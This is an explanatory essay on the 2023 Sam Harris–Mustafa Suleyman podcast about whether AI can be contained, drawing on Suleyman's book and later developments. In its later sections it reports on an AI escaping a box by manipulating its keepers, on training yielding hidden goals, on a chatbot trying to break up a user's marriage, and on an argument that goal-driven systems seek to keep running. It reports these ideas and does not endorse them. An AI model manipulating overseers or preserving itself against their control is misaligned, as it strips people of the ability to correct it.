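# Sam Harris and Mustafa Suleyman on whether AI can be contained (Making Sense #332, 2023)

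## The 2023 conversation and the two people in it

On 28 August 2023 the American writer Sam Harris published a podcast conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, a British entrepreneur who had co-founded two artificial intelligence (AI) companies. They differed over whether people can keep control of AI as it grows more powerful, gets cheaper and reaches more users. Suleyman said that people must keep control and that it was "definitely not too late". Harris suspected it was already too late and asked whether containment, Suleyman's word for the ability to limit a technology or shut it down, was "even a dream at this point".

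The conversation is episode 332 of Harris's podcast, *Making Sense*. Harris (2023) describes it in *Can We Contain Artificial Intelligence?* as a discussion of Suleyman's new book, *The Coming Wave*. Suleyman wrote the book with the researcher Michael Bhaskar, and it came out in September 2023. It covers new technologies, mainly AI and synthetic biology (the redesign of living organisms) and, to a lesser extent, robotics.

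### Mustafa Suleyman

Suleyman came to AI from charity work and mediation. He told Harris that he left Oxford, where he was studying philosophy, at the end of his second year to help start a telephone counselling service for young British Muslims. He then worked on human rights policy for Ken Livingstone, the mayor of London, and at 22 co-founded a conflict-resolution consultancy. In 2009 he worked on the Copenhagen climate negotiations, which ended without the agreement he had hoped for, and he decided that he would miss the most important change of his lifetime if he stayed out of technology. Demis Hassabis was his best friend's older brother. The two began talking over poker in a London casino about what machines might do for the world, and they founded DeepMind with Shane Legg in 2010.

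Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on definitions of intelligence, defined it as the ability to perform well across a wide range of environments. DeepMind therefore set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is competent at all kinds of intellectual work, whereas earlier programs had each done one job. Google bought the company in 2014.

Much of the first half hour of the conversation is a history of DeepMind's results. DQN, the system that caught Google's attention, learned to play about 50 old Atari games at a human level from only the pixels on the screen and the score. AlphaGo studied hundreds of thousands of human games of Go and then beat a champion, partly with a move that an expert commentator at first called a mistake. Suleyman, who was in the commentary room, recalled that the commentator took 15 minutes to change his mind. (Harris credited the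 move to AlphaZero, but that was a later program.) AlphaZero used no human games. It played against itself and, as Harris remembered it, overtook AlphaGo within about a day. AlphaFold predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, when laboratory experiments had established about 190,000. Suleyman used these results to argue that the same general methods worked on one problem after another and improved with more computing power. He also took the surprising Go move as evidence that a machine could "invent new knowledge", which had been DeepMind's purpose.

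After a decade at DeepMind, Suleyman became a vice president at Google for AI products and policy. He left in 2022 and co-founded Inflection AI, which made a conversational assistant named Pi. At the time of the podcast, he was running a company that trained very large models while arguing for limits on them. When he asked how society could hold the makers of such models to account, he added "myself included".

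Suleyman's position has since become much more powerful. Microsoft (2024) announced in March 2024 that he would head a new organisation, Microsoft AI, in charge of its Copilot assistant and other consumer products. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at first barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. By November 2025 those limits were being lifted, and Fortune (2025) reported that Suleyman had formed a "superintelligence" team and taken charge of it. A reorganisation in March 2026 moved Copilot to another executive, as Nadella and Suleyman explained to staff in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. GeekWire described Suleyman's remaining job as building Microsoft's most advanced models and leading its superintelligence work. He still held that job in September 2026, when he told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI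 chief*, that the leading laboratories should now coordinate on safety and disclose to third parties how capable their models are.

### Sam Harris

Harris, who is not an AI researcher, has a philosophy degree from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from the University of California, Los Angeles. His books include *The End of Faith*, *The Moral Landscape* and *Waking Up* (Harris, 2023). He became interested in AI at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico at the start of 2015, where he met Hassabis and, he said, first grasped "how big a deal this was going to be". He met Suleyman in Los Angeles at about the same time, through a shared interest in religious extremism. Some years before the conversation, he gave a TED talk on whether people could build AI without losing control of it.

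Harris explained his reasoning at length in another 2023 interview, *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!*, for The Diary Of A CEO. He assumes that intelligence does not require living tissue and that people will keep improving their machines, at whatever speed, because every small gain in intelligence is valuable. From these two assumptions, he concludes that machines will one day be more intelligent than people. He then argues that the less intelligent party in any relationship is in danger because it cannot understand what the other is doing or predict what it will do next. As an example, he imagines that dogs had invented humans to look after them. This would have gone well for about ten thousand years, but if a deadly virus began to jump from dogs to children, people might kill all the dogs, and the dogs would not understand why.

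Alignment is the problem of building an AI system whose goals fit human interests and continue to fit them as it grows more capable. Some people have told Harris that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be a good one. He replies that there must be many possible minds superior to ours, and that more of them would be misaligned with human well-being than aligned with it. This reply is weaker than the rest of his argument, because developers do not pick a mind at random. They train it toward particular behaviour, so the number of bad designs does not settle how likely they are to end up with one. Harris does establish that we cannot assume good conduct will come with intelligence, and that somebody has to work for it.

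Sam Harris was still discussing AI in April 2026, when he spoke with the technology ethicist Tristan Harris in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* about the race between AI laboratories.

### AI in the summer of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months before the podcast, and it was the first large language model most of the public had used. A large language model is a program that learns from text, trillions of words in the biggest cases, to predict what comes next in a passage. In doing so, it learns to answer questions, write essays and produce computer code. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had 175 billion of them.

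A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Developers of frontier models usually keep the parameters on their own computers and sell access. Other developers publish the parameters of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. These are open-weight models, though both speakers say "open source". Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. To convey the scale, Harris repeated a comparison from Suleyman's book: if each calculation in the largest language models were a drop of water, they would fill the Pacific Ocean.

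Public alarm had grown along with the technology. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Harris found Hinton's change of heart "quite inscrutable", because he thought the grounds for concern had been obvious all along.

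### A disagreement between two worried people

Harris had recently debated Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose views were much further from his own and who dismissed the idea that AI might destroy humanity. In *Debating the Future of AI*, Harris lists the alignment problem and regulation among the subjects they discussed. When Harris pressed him on how people would stop an AI on which everything depended, Andreessen suggested turning off the internet. Harris told The Diary Of A CEO he could hardly believe the answer was serious. By contrast, Harris said in his introduction to the Suleyman conversation that Suleyman shared many of his concerns "with different points of emphasis".

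Harris and Suleyman differed in emphasis on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. Suleyman said that talk of it had been "a bit of a distraction". He thought people had spent far too much time on one scenario in particular, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself and suddenly takes control of the world. He worried more about the flood of misinformation that cheap AI would make possible, and about almost anyone having powers that had once required an organisation. He added that he cared "very deeply" about existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something close to it.

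They were closer than this contrast suggests. Harris also had two worries, and he had told The Diary Of A CEO that misuse of existing AI might make life "unlivable" before anything superintelligent arrived. Suleyman went on to lead a team with superintelligence in its name. That doesn't necessarily contradict what he said in 2023, when he objected to a story about a sudden takeover and to the attention it received, and already expected models to grow vastly more powerful. But anyone who took him to mean that superintelligence was too remote to bother with would not have expected him to lead such a team.

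The two men did agree that the risks were real. Suleyman called the incentives to build AI "absolutely overwhelming" for governments and scientists as well as companies, and Harris had already said that there was no brake to pull. They also agreed that AI differs in kind from earlier machines because it takes over thinking itself. Suleyman saw this as a reason for hope as well as fear. He argued that everything people have made is a product of intelligence, so cheap intelligence would be valuable almost everywhere. Within 10 or 15 years, he said, billions of people might have access to the best doctor or teacher in the world, just as the very rich cannot buy a better smartphone than everyone else. He expected one of the most productive periods in history and thought it might also be one of the most unstable.

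Their views on employment follow from the same premise. Economists commonly answer fears of mass unemployment by pointing to farming, where machines removed most of the jobs and people found other work that nobody had foreseen. Harris doubted that this would happen again with a technology that was "a true replacement for human intelligence", and he noted that it was reaching office work before manual work. Suleyman had never found the comparison with farming compelling either. He said AI had progressed from recognising images and sounds to generating them and then to reading and writing text, and had acquired abilities, such as creativity, that people had thought out of reach. He concluded that AI tools were "only temporarily augmenting" human workers, and he declined to quibble over whether the change would take five years or fifteen. Neither man offered employment figures, and evidence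 of what machines can do does not quite show that employers will have no use for people. Suleyman has since been more cautious about the short term. Okemwa (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* that Suleyman said in June 2026 that AI would automate routine tasks but would not take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months. Okemwa treated this as a retreat from an earlier forecast, but it does not change Suleyman's long-range claim of 2023.

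### Suleyman's earlier worries and the DeepMind ethics board

*The Coming Wave* surprised Harris, who had not realised how worried Suleyman was. He said that in conversations some years earlier, DeepMind's founders had put "a fairly brave face" on dangers that were making other people frantic. He asked whether Suleyman had always felt this way or had become worried only recently, like Hinton.

Suleyman answered that he had worried since the company's first days. The business plan that the founders took to Silicon Valley in 2010 promised to build AGI "safely and ethically for the benefit of everyone". He said that as a condition of selling DeepMind to Google, they required an ethics and safety board with some independent members to oversee the technology in the public interest. The conditions also barred the use of DeepMind's work for state surveillance or for military purposes such as autonomous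 weapons. Later, inside Google, he tried other oversight boards, charters and independent audits.

Other accounts support the main point. Hurn (2017), in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, confirmed that Google had agreed to a board as part of the acquisition, for which it reportedly paid £400 million. In a 2026 *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis and DeepMind, a contributor to the forum LessWrong wrote that Suleyman had been the most eager of the company's leaders to press Google for one. His concern therefore predated his own book. It is less clear what the board achieved. According to Hurn, neither company confirmed its existence when they announced the sale, and the public learned of it only through a leak to the news site The Information. Senior people at DeepMind later cited the board as proof that they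 took ethics seriously, but three years after the sale a journalist was still asking what had become of it. Outsiders cannot judge from a private agreement of this kind whether anyone is in control, and Suleyman's book calls for control that people can demonstrate.

Suleyman called the reluctance he met when he raised such subjects "pessimism aversion". People who could not bear a dark conversation about the future would accuse him of lacking optimism. He applied these labels to himself inconsistently. He told Harris that he was "absolutely an optimist" and, about twelve minutes later, that optimism and pessimism were both biases. In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, an interview about the same book, he said he was neither an optimist nor a pessimist.

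### What survives of the conversation in public

The free recording lasts about 55 minutes and breaks off while Suleyman is describing how fast compute has grown. The rest is for subscribers to Harris's website. The free part has a software-generated transcript with some glaring errors, such as "demissus obvious" for Demis Hassabis. Short phrases in plain English are safe to quote from it, but names and long passages are much less reliable.

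The public has only the list of subjects in Harris's episode description for the part of the conversation reserved for subscribers. The subjects listed after the point where the free recording stops are the redistribution of wealth, ways to add friction to the release of AI, regulatory capture (the bending of rules to suit the companies they govern), digital watermarks that would identify machine-made content, conflict and cooperation with China, and monopolies in the supply chain. The list doesn't include either man's position on these subjects, so Suleyman's views on them have to come from his book and from what he has said elsewhere.

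## Why Suleyman thinks technology spreads and must still be contained

Containment is the main idea of Suleyman's book, *The Coming Wave*. In the glossary, he and Bhaskar define it more broadly than in everyday use, as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". Their first chapter says an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms working at every level would provide that ability. Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, adds that people should have it at any stage of a technology's development or use, and that containment sometimes means preventing a technology from spreading at all. When Harris asked him what the containment problem was, Suleyman answered that people should be able to "demonstrate to ourselves" that their inventions remain accountable to humans and within human control.

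These definitions require different degrees of control. To close down a technology, governments would have to end its use everywhere. Elsewhere in *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar write that containment usually means "meaningful control", such as the power to stop one use, change the direction of research or keep a tool from dangerous people. Regulators have this weaker control over medicines, since they can withdraw a drug but could not stop the world from making drugs. Most of the book's proposals would provide this weaker control, although much of its pessimism is about closing a technology down.

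Containment also differs from alignment. Suleyman and Bhaskar point out that every developer of a sufficiently powerful AI would have to solve alignment again. Even if one company aligned its own model perfectly, a criminal group might build another that was not aligned. Containment extends to the people and organisations behind a system, so in principle it could stop a developer who did not care about alignment. It is also broader than physically isolating one AI. Isolation is part of the first of the book's ten steps, and most of the other nine concern institutions and the public.

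The containment problem is the tendency of technologies to spread widely and to have effects that nobody can predict or control. Suleyman writes that Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording thoughts and helping blind people, and was horrified that most people just wanted to play music. Refrigerator makers did not intend to damage the ozone layer with chlorofluorocarbons. Suleyman calls effects that directly contradict a technology's purpose "revenge effects", as when overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. He does not think that unpredictability excuses inventors, since their early decisions can still shape what happens.

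### The argument step by step

Suleyman and Bhaskar spread their argument over a dozen chapters. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Useful general-purpose technologies, which make many other technologies possible, become cheaper and easier to use, and they spread.
2. AI and synthetic biology are general-purpose technologies, so they will spread too.
3. As they spread, they will give many people powers that only states and large organisations used to have.
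4. Four features make them harder to contain than earlier technologies: asymmetry, hyper-evolution, omni-use and autonomy.
5. If nobody contains them, sooner or later someone will cause a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident.
6. Halting the technology would bring stagnation, and policing everyone who might misuse it would bring a surveillance state.
7. People must therefore find a narrow path between openness and control.

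Technologies spread because makers compete to supply useful inventions, which lowers prices and increases demand further. Carl Benz patented what many regard as the first proper car in 1886, but he had sold only 1,709 vehicles by 1900. Henry Ford's assembly line then made the car a mass product, and the world now has some 2 billion combustion engines. Suleyman and Bhaskar also cite the economist William Nordhaus, who calculated that the labour that produced 54 minutes of good light in the eighteenth century now produces more than 50 years of it. They see the same pattern in biology, where reading a human genome cost $1 billion in 2003 and well under $1,000 by 2022.

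Low cost matters more when a technology gives its users power. In a short summary of the book, Bhaskar and Suleyman observe that only governments or a rich elite could build a steam-powered factory, an aircraft carrier or a nuclear power plant. They expect almost anyone to be able to use the new tools. Computers and the internet made it cheap to broadcast information, and AI will make it cheap to act on that information. Suleyman uses the term artificial capable intelligence (ACI) for AI that can carry out a wide range of complex tasks without being fully general. His test is whether an AI can make a million dollars online. He told Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast as the book came out, that an AI might plausibly do this within two years if a person handled tasks such as registering the company and managing the bank account.

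The book's most alarming example is a university seminar held shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor showed that machines for making DNA to order cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fitted on a bench, and concluded that one person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Suleyman and Bhaskar write that the audience objected that such diseases must be hard to create, or that somebody could secure the databases and the equipment. Suleyman treats these replies as pessimism aversion. Some of them may have been, but they are also claims about biology and security that could be true, and he does not answer them when he tells the story. The figure of a billion is the estimate of a speaker he does not name.

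The four features explain why Suleyman expects more trouble from AI and synthetic biology than from cars or electric light:

- **Asymmetry** means that a small force can do great damage to a large one, as cheap drones can in war.
- **Hyper-evolution** is very fast improvement. DeepMind's AlphaFold began as a week-long experiment in 2016 and two years later beat 98 established teams in a competition to predict protein shapes.
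- **Omni-use** means that one technology serves a great many purposes, good and bad. In 2020 an AI system searched 100 million molecules and found a new antibiotic, halicin. A similar search could look for poisons.
- **Autonomy** means that a system acts without constant human direction, as a self-driving car does in traffic.

Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that all technology is asymmetric and omni-use to some extent, but they consider the new degree of autonomy a break with the past. Of the four features, omni-use makes a ban most difficult, because a government that outlawed the software to prevent the search for poisons would also lose the antibiotics. In *AI's Wave*, a largely critical review, Mitcham and Fuchs regard this picture of a fast-changing technology with innumerable uses as the book's core analytical contribution.

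### Catastrophe, stagnation and surveillance

The catastrophes Suleyman and Bhaskar fear include huge cyberattacks, automated wars and engineered pandemics. They admit that each may be unlikely but argue that the possible harm is large enough to demand attention. The Black Death killed up to 30 per cent of the world's population, compared with about 3 per cent for the Second World War. Disasters can also happen without malice. In 2007 a leaking pipe at Britain's Pirbright Institute, which includes laboratories of the highest security class, caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease that cost £147 million. The SARS virus has escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China. These accidents are better evidence than the seminar because they happened in places where professionals were trying to prevent them.

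Small risks also add up. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 40 per cent. But Suleyman and Bhaskar do not estimate the yearly chance, so their "sooner or later" could mean a decade or many centuries.

The obvious remedies are also dangerous. If anyone with a laptop or a bench-top laboratory could cause a disaster, a government determined to prevent it would have to watch nearly everyone, and a frightened public might welcome this after a first attack. According to Suleyman and Bhaskar, about half of the world's billion surveillance cameras are already in China. They doubt that states or companies would agree to stop developing the technology, and they think stopping would be dangerous anyway. They estimate that, as populations age and resources run short, the world would need to become two or three times as productive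 just to maintain its current standard of living. They call a balance that avoids both catastrophe and a surveillance state "the narrow path", and they expect it to get narrower as the technology gets cheaper.

Reviewers have questioned whether the choice is so stark. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed *The Coming Wave* for Air University, objected that the book neglects gradual adaptation, which might produce many outcomes between the two extremes. Shapiro, a professor of law and philosophy at Yale, asked why AI could not solve containment if, as Suleyman expects, it can solve climate change. One answer is that a country gains from cheap clean energy even if its rivals do nothing, while containment requires rivals to accept limits together. AI would also have to solve containment before somebody used it to cause the harm that containment is meant to prevent. Shapiro's objection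 is stronger for problems such as software security, where the same AI can help defenders find and repair weaknesses.

### From "not possible" to "must be possible"

The first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". The titles are compatible because the first describes present conditions. Suleyman and Bhaskar repeat in chapter 13 that containment is "not possible in our current world". It might be possible with stronger institutions and different incentives. A reviewer for Raspberry Pi Official Magazine nonetheless complained that Suleyman ends by recommending the containment he dismissed at the start.

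When Suleyman says technology must be contained, he means that containment is needed, which doesn't show that it is possible. He has some separate evidence that it is. Governments have restricted a few dangerous technologies, and a handful of firms control the supply of advanced chips, which gives governments a way to slow AI down. His ten steps describe what else governments and others could do. But Suleyman and Bhaskar also write that "right now no one has such a plan", and they treat the design of a reliable off switch as an open question.

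Mitcham and Fuchs reckon that three-quarters of the book supports the claim that containment is impossible, and they find many of its proposals naive. Air University's reviewer considers most of the steps unattainable because of cost and bureaucracy. The Society of Professional Economists' reviewer of *The Coming Wave* thinks the recommendations make sense and likes the idea of a global pact against AI proliferation, but does not expect one soon. Suleyman argues that people can slow and steer parts of the technology, but containing all of it remains a hope. When he told Harris it was "definitely not too late", he sounded more confident than he does anywhere in the book's first chapter.

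### Is the spread of technology a law?

Suleyman told Harris that the spread of useful inventions was a "law of technology". He said that all useful technologies, "real general purpose technologies", have spread far and wide and become cheaper. If an invention failed to spread, he could reply that it had not been a real general-purpose technology, and then no evidence could count against the law. The book has the same problem, because Suleyman and Bhaskar define a wave as the global spread of a generation of technology, which makes it true by definition that waves spread. They also rely on a study that counted 24 general-purpose technologies, from farming to the internet, but every item they name from it is a success, so these examples can't show how often inventions fail to spread.

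We can test the claim if "general-purpose" means only that a technology makes many others possible, because people can often judge that before the technology has spread. By that definition, nuclear technology looks like an exception. It provides electricity, ship propulsion and medical materials as well as bombs, yet only a few states have nuclear weapons. Suleyman and Bhaskar accept that it remained contained. They credit the deliberate policy of the nuclear powers and the great cost and complexity of the weapons. They also list other "glimmers of containment": moratoriums on biological and chemical weapons, the Paris climate agreement, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out substances that damage the ozone layer. But they say that such efforts cover very specific technologies and that none has halted a whole wave.

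The reply is partly right, since nobody has halted electricity or the computer. But CFCs had spread around the world before governments phased them out, so wide use does not rule out later control, at least where manufacturers can find a substitute. Expense and determined opposition have held back nuclear weapons for eight decades. Other attempts at control failed, such as the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic script. A printing press is much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon, and an AI model is easier still once its parameters are public. But training a new frontier model takes a very large stock of advanced chips.

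Governments also learn little from a law of technological spread that has no timetable. The French inventor Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a kind of steam-powered car in the eighteenth century, well over a hundred years before Ford's Model T. A delay that long would give people most of what they want from containment. Mitcham and Fuchs say that professional historians of technology would call the wave metaphor simplistic, and the Society of Professional Economists' reviewer did not see technology "sweeping all before it". The evidence supports a strong tendency for technology to spread, depending on price, demand and ease of copying. That is enough reason for Suleyman to worry about AI, but it leaves more room for exceptions than a law would.

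### What Suleyman's numbers show

The first of two calculations Suleyman gave Harris concerned GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Three years after its release, he said, developers were regularly training models with broadly the same abilities and only 2 billion parameters, making them about 88 times smaller. A model of this type uses nearly all of its parameters for each piece of text it produces, so the cost of running it falls roughly in proportion to its size. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 would fill 350 gigabytes and a 2-billion-parameter model only 4, which an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. Suleyman and Bhaskar's book gives a more modest figure, saying that Inflection matched GPT-3 with a system one twenty-fifth the size, or 7 billion parameters.

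Suleyman's second calculation was of the growth in compute used for training. He said that DQN, DeepMind's Atari player, used two petaflops in 2013 and that Inflection's latest models used five billion times as much. A petaflop is a million billion (10<sup>15</sup>) operations. Engineers normally use "petaflops" to mean operations per second, but Suleyman used it loosely for the total operations in a training run. On that reading, DQN took 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations and Inflection's models took 10<sup>25</sup>. Growth of five billion times in ten years is about 9.3 times a year, which he rounded to ten. The book gives the same start and end points but rounds the total growth down to nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten), whereas he told Harris it was ten.

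He compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling. If it doubles every 18 months, it grows about 100-fold in ten years. On his numbers, training compute grew 50 million times more than that. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth, because DQN was a small system even for 2013. More importantly, much of the growth came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer, so it reflects rising spending as well as better technology.

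The GPT-3 figures show an existing ability becoming cheap enough for almost anyone, while the compute figures show the newest abilities becoming so expensive to create that only a few firms could afford them. Both can be true if abilities first appear in a few companies and reach everyone else after a delay. That delay would be the time available to decide what to do about them.

### Two forecasts

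Suleyman made two forecasts that people can now check. In their 2023 book, Suleyman and Bhaskar wrote that AI looked set to reach human-level performance on "a very wide range of tasks" within three years. They did not say how wide, but by late 2026 models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Performance was still uneven. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that, when given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of them unaided. The forecast holds up because it claimed a wide range of tasks rather than all of them.

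Suleyman also forecast when everyone would have access to frontier models. He told Harris that models like GPT-4 would be "open source in the next two to three years", or between August 2025 and August 2026. His GPT-3 example suggests that he meant models with equal abilities, whether or not OpenAI ever published GPT-4 itself. Such a model arrived sooner than he expected. In July 2024, 11 months after the podcast and 16 months after the release of GPT-4, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that performed about as well as GPT-4 in Meta's own tests.

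In late 2026, the best open-weight models were still some months behind the best models that companies sold access to, and the leading laboratories had stronger models that they had not released. Prices had fallen faster than model size did in Suleyman's example, where a model shrank 88-fold in three years, or about 4.4-fold a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year.

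Suleyman did not think the open models of 2023 were dangerous. He told Wiblin that Meta's release of Llama 2 had not materially increased the risk of catastrophe, since bad actors could already find the same knowledge on the web. He worried about models two to four orders of magnitude beyond those, which might give individuals the power of organisations or even states. He called a policy of publishing every new generation "naive open source". He acknowledged a "total conflict of interest", because limits on free models would help companies like his own.

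He also suggested making open models safer by removing material about biological and chemical weapons before training. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, has since tried something similar with hacking. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33, and Moonshot made its parameters public in November 2026. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, so developers may have more success in removing specialised knowledge about pathogens.

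## Whether it was already too late in 2023

After Suleyman defined containment, Harris asked him whether "we've lost the moment already". People who worried about AI safety had long imagined that moment as one when researchers at a company like DeepMind would make a breakthrough, realise it was fundamentally different from anything before it, and stop to ask whether it was safe to work with, release or connect to other software. In the meantime it would be an "oracle in a box", an advanced AI with no internet connection that could do nothing until its makers had tested it and let it out.

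Harris thought that this moment had never come. His argument runs as follows:

1. The makers of a dangerous AI can withhold it only if they recognise the danger while they have the only copy.
2. They therefore have to isolate each new model until they have tested it.
3. By 2023 companies had connected their most powerful models to other software, and millions of people were using them.
4. Anyone could download open versions of the next best models.
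5. The chance to decide had therefore passed, and containment might not be "even a dream at this point".

The third step is somewhat overstated. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, or cut the model's connections, whereas nobody can recall parameters that people have downloaded. So in 2023 the laboratories could still withhold their next model. Harris had better grounds for doubting that they would, because they had got used to releasing whatever was useful.

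Harris returned to the subject in Making Sense's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), where he spoke with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, who later ran it. The institute had tried to solve alignment, decided that nobody would solve it in time, and turned to warning the public. Harris told Yudkowsky he was surprised that the moment of decision was not happening, but he acknowledged that the most powerful models might still be in a box.

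Yudkowsky said he had discussed the box to answer people who told him, years earlier, that superintelligence was no threat because they could keep it in a fortress on the moon and blow up the fortress if anything went wrong. They would have laughed if he had replied that companies would train AI on computers connected to the internet, before any safety testing. He argued instead that even careful companies would fail, because an isolated AI could manipulate the people who talked to it. "In reality, the future companies are just careless," he told Harris. The box was therefore an assumption that favored his opponents, and his conclusion that containment would fail is easier to defend without it.

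### "Plenty of time"

Suleyman told Harris that it was "definitely not too late". He said 2023 was "really just the beginning" and that people had "plenty of time" to address the problem.

Suleyman did not say how much time, but his other statements imply a range. He had told Wiblin he worried about open models two to four orders of magnitude beyond those of 2023, and he told Harris that training compute was growing by one order of magnitude a year. At that rate, developers would reach the models he feared between 2025 and 2027. He also told Harris that openness would become a "different question" after another three to five generations of models. GPT-4 followed GPT-3 by nearly three years, so five more generations at that pace would take until about 2037. The shorter estimates leave little time for diplomacy. The Copenhagen climate talks, which Suleyman attended, failed in 2009, and governments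 did not conclude the Paris agreement until 2015.

AI has since advanced quickly. By September 2025, as Harris's guests noted on Making Sense, models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, although they still failed some simple riddles. But by December 2026 nobody had used AI to cause a catastrophe on the scale *The Coming Wave* describes, so Suleyman was right that the models of 2023 had not made one inevitable. His answer is weaker on Harris's other concern, whether a laboratory would stop when it needed to.

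### Openness now and openness later

Suleyman also defended building AI in public. He said that the more models "happen in the open", the more people can examine them, test them under pressure and hold them accountable. He thought it was "great" that this was happening in open source. Harris recognised this as the philosophy of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wanted people to use early systems so that developers could learn from them before building anything really worrying.

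Public use does expose faults. Harris's guests in 2025 recalled an early Microsoft chatbot, known as Sydney, that declared its love for a reporter and tried to break up his marriage. Harris mentioned Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which described itself in Nazi terms after millions of people had begun asking it questions. He meant this as an example of careless release, but it also shows the public finding what the developer had missed. Finding faults this way works if a fault does little harm before somebody notices it and the developer can then correct it. xAI could change Grok because it ran on the company's own computers. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model, whose parameters are published, more closely than one they can only use through a website, but the developer cannot recall or correct other people's copies.

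Suleyman called openness a great thing "for where we are today" but warned that this would change if compute kept growing for several more generations, which he said everyone expected. These statements are consistent only if openness stops being a good thing at some point and somebody recognises the change in time.

A fixed limit on training compute would be easy to measure, but it would miss a growing number of dangerous models each year as smaller models became more capable. In Suleyman's own example, developers had matched GPT-3's abilities with a model about 88 times smaller. A better rule would be to stop publishing parameters once a model could, for instance, give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. But a developer would have to test for that ability before publication, while it still had the only copy. Deciding then whether to release the model is very close to the decision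 Harris described. Suleyman's policy of openness for now would therefore still require developers to contain new models, at least temporarily.

### "Complete nonsense"

When Harris raised the idea of keeping an AI in a box, Suleyman said it was "complete nonsense" to suppose that researchers could hide an oracle in a bunker and probe it until they had proved it safe. He said the idea "totally ignores the history of all technologies", arguing that as soon as one person invents something, millions of others have roughly the same idea within weeks, months or years. If a laboratory hid its best model, rivals would soon have models just as good.

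This is a sound objection to a permanent box, but a temporary one could still be useful. Open models took 16 months to match GPT-4, and a laboratory can do a lot of testing in that time. *The Coming Wave* itself recommends physical isolation. Suleyman also disagreed with Yudkowsky less than his language suggests. Both expected the box to fail, Suleyman because somebody else would build another AI and Yudkowsky because the AI would get out.

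The history of technology supports Harris's view more than Suleyman's. If every useful general-purpose technology spreads, AI will too, and nobody will be able to close it down, as Harris suspected. Suleyman can avoid this conclusion by treating his law as a tendency with exceptions and delays, or by relying on the weaker meaning of containment, control over particular uses. In that weaker sense it was not too late in 2023, because a government could regulate the companies that sold access to AI even while free copies circulated, though it could not get those copies back.

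### Superintelligence or cheap power

Suleyman told Harris that the mistaken idea of the box was "attached to the super intelligence framing". He wanted to talk about what ordinary people and criminals would soon be able to do with AI, and said he was "not talking about AIs running out of control".

Suleyman instead proposed a "modern Turing test" for ACI, which would judge a system by what it can do. Alan Turing's original test, proposed in 1950, asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Suleyman expected an ACI to use other companies' software, read a web page and click its buttons, make telephone calls, and deal with other AIs as well as people. Harris later agreed with part of this view. He told Yudkowsky and Soares that the Turing test had mattered for about five seconds, because language models were so fluent that people could tell they were machines.

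There are good reasons for Suleyman's emphasis. People can test for capabilities without agreeing on what intelligence is, and AI can give a criminal dangerous abilities long before it surpasses the best human minds. There are also practical measures against misuse, such as tighter control of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which would be useful even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. In June 2026 Suleyman, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Meta's AI chief asked the US Congress for such control to prevent people from using AI to make dangerous pathogens, as InternetUA reported in *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026).

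But measures against misuse assume that an AI does what its user wants, and Harris thought the reasons to doubt this had always been "self-evident". He argued that most possible minds would be misaligned, but this did not account for developers training their systems toward particular behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a possible answer. They say that developers grow a model more than they design it. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers to improve the output, and engineers understand this process but not the model it produces. Training rewards good behaviour, but different goals could produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky compared this to the examinations for officials in imperial China, which required essays on Confucian ethics. The people who were promoted knew what the examiners wanted to read, but they were not always ethical.

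Soares also answered the common objection that a machine has no survival instinct. A robot sent across a busy road to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid buses, because it cannot deliver the coffee if one destroys it. A system with almost any goal has a similar reason to keep itself running.

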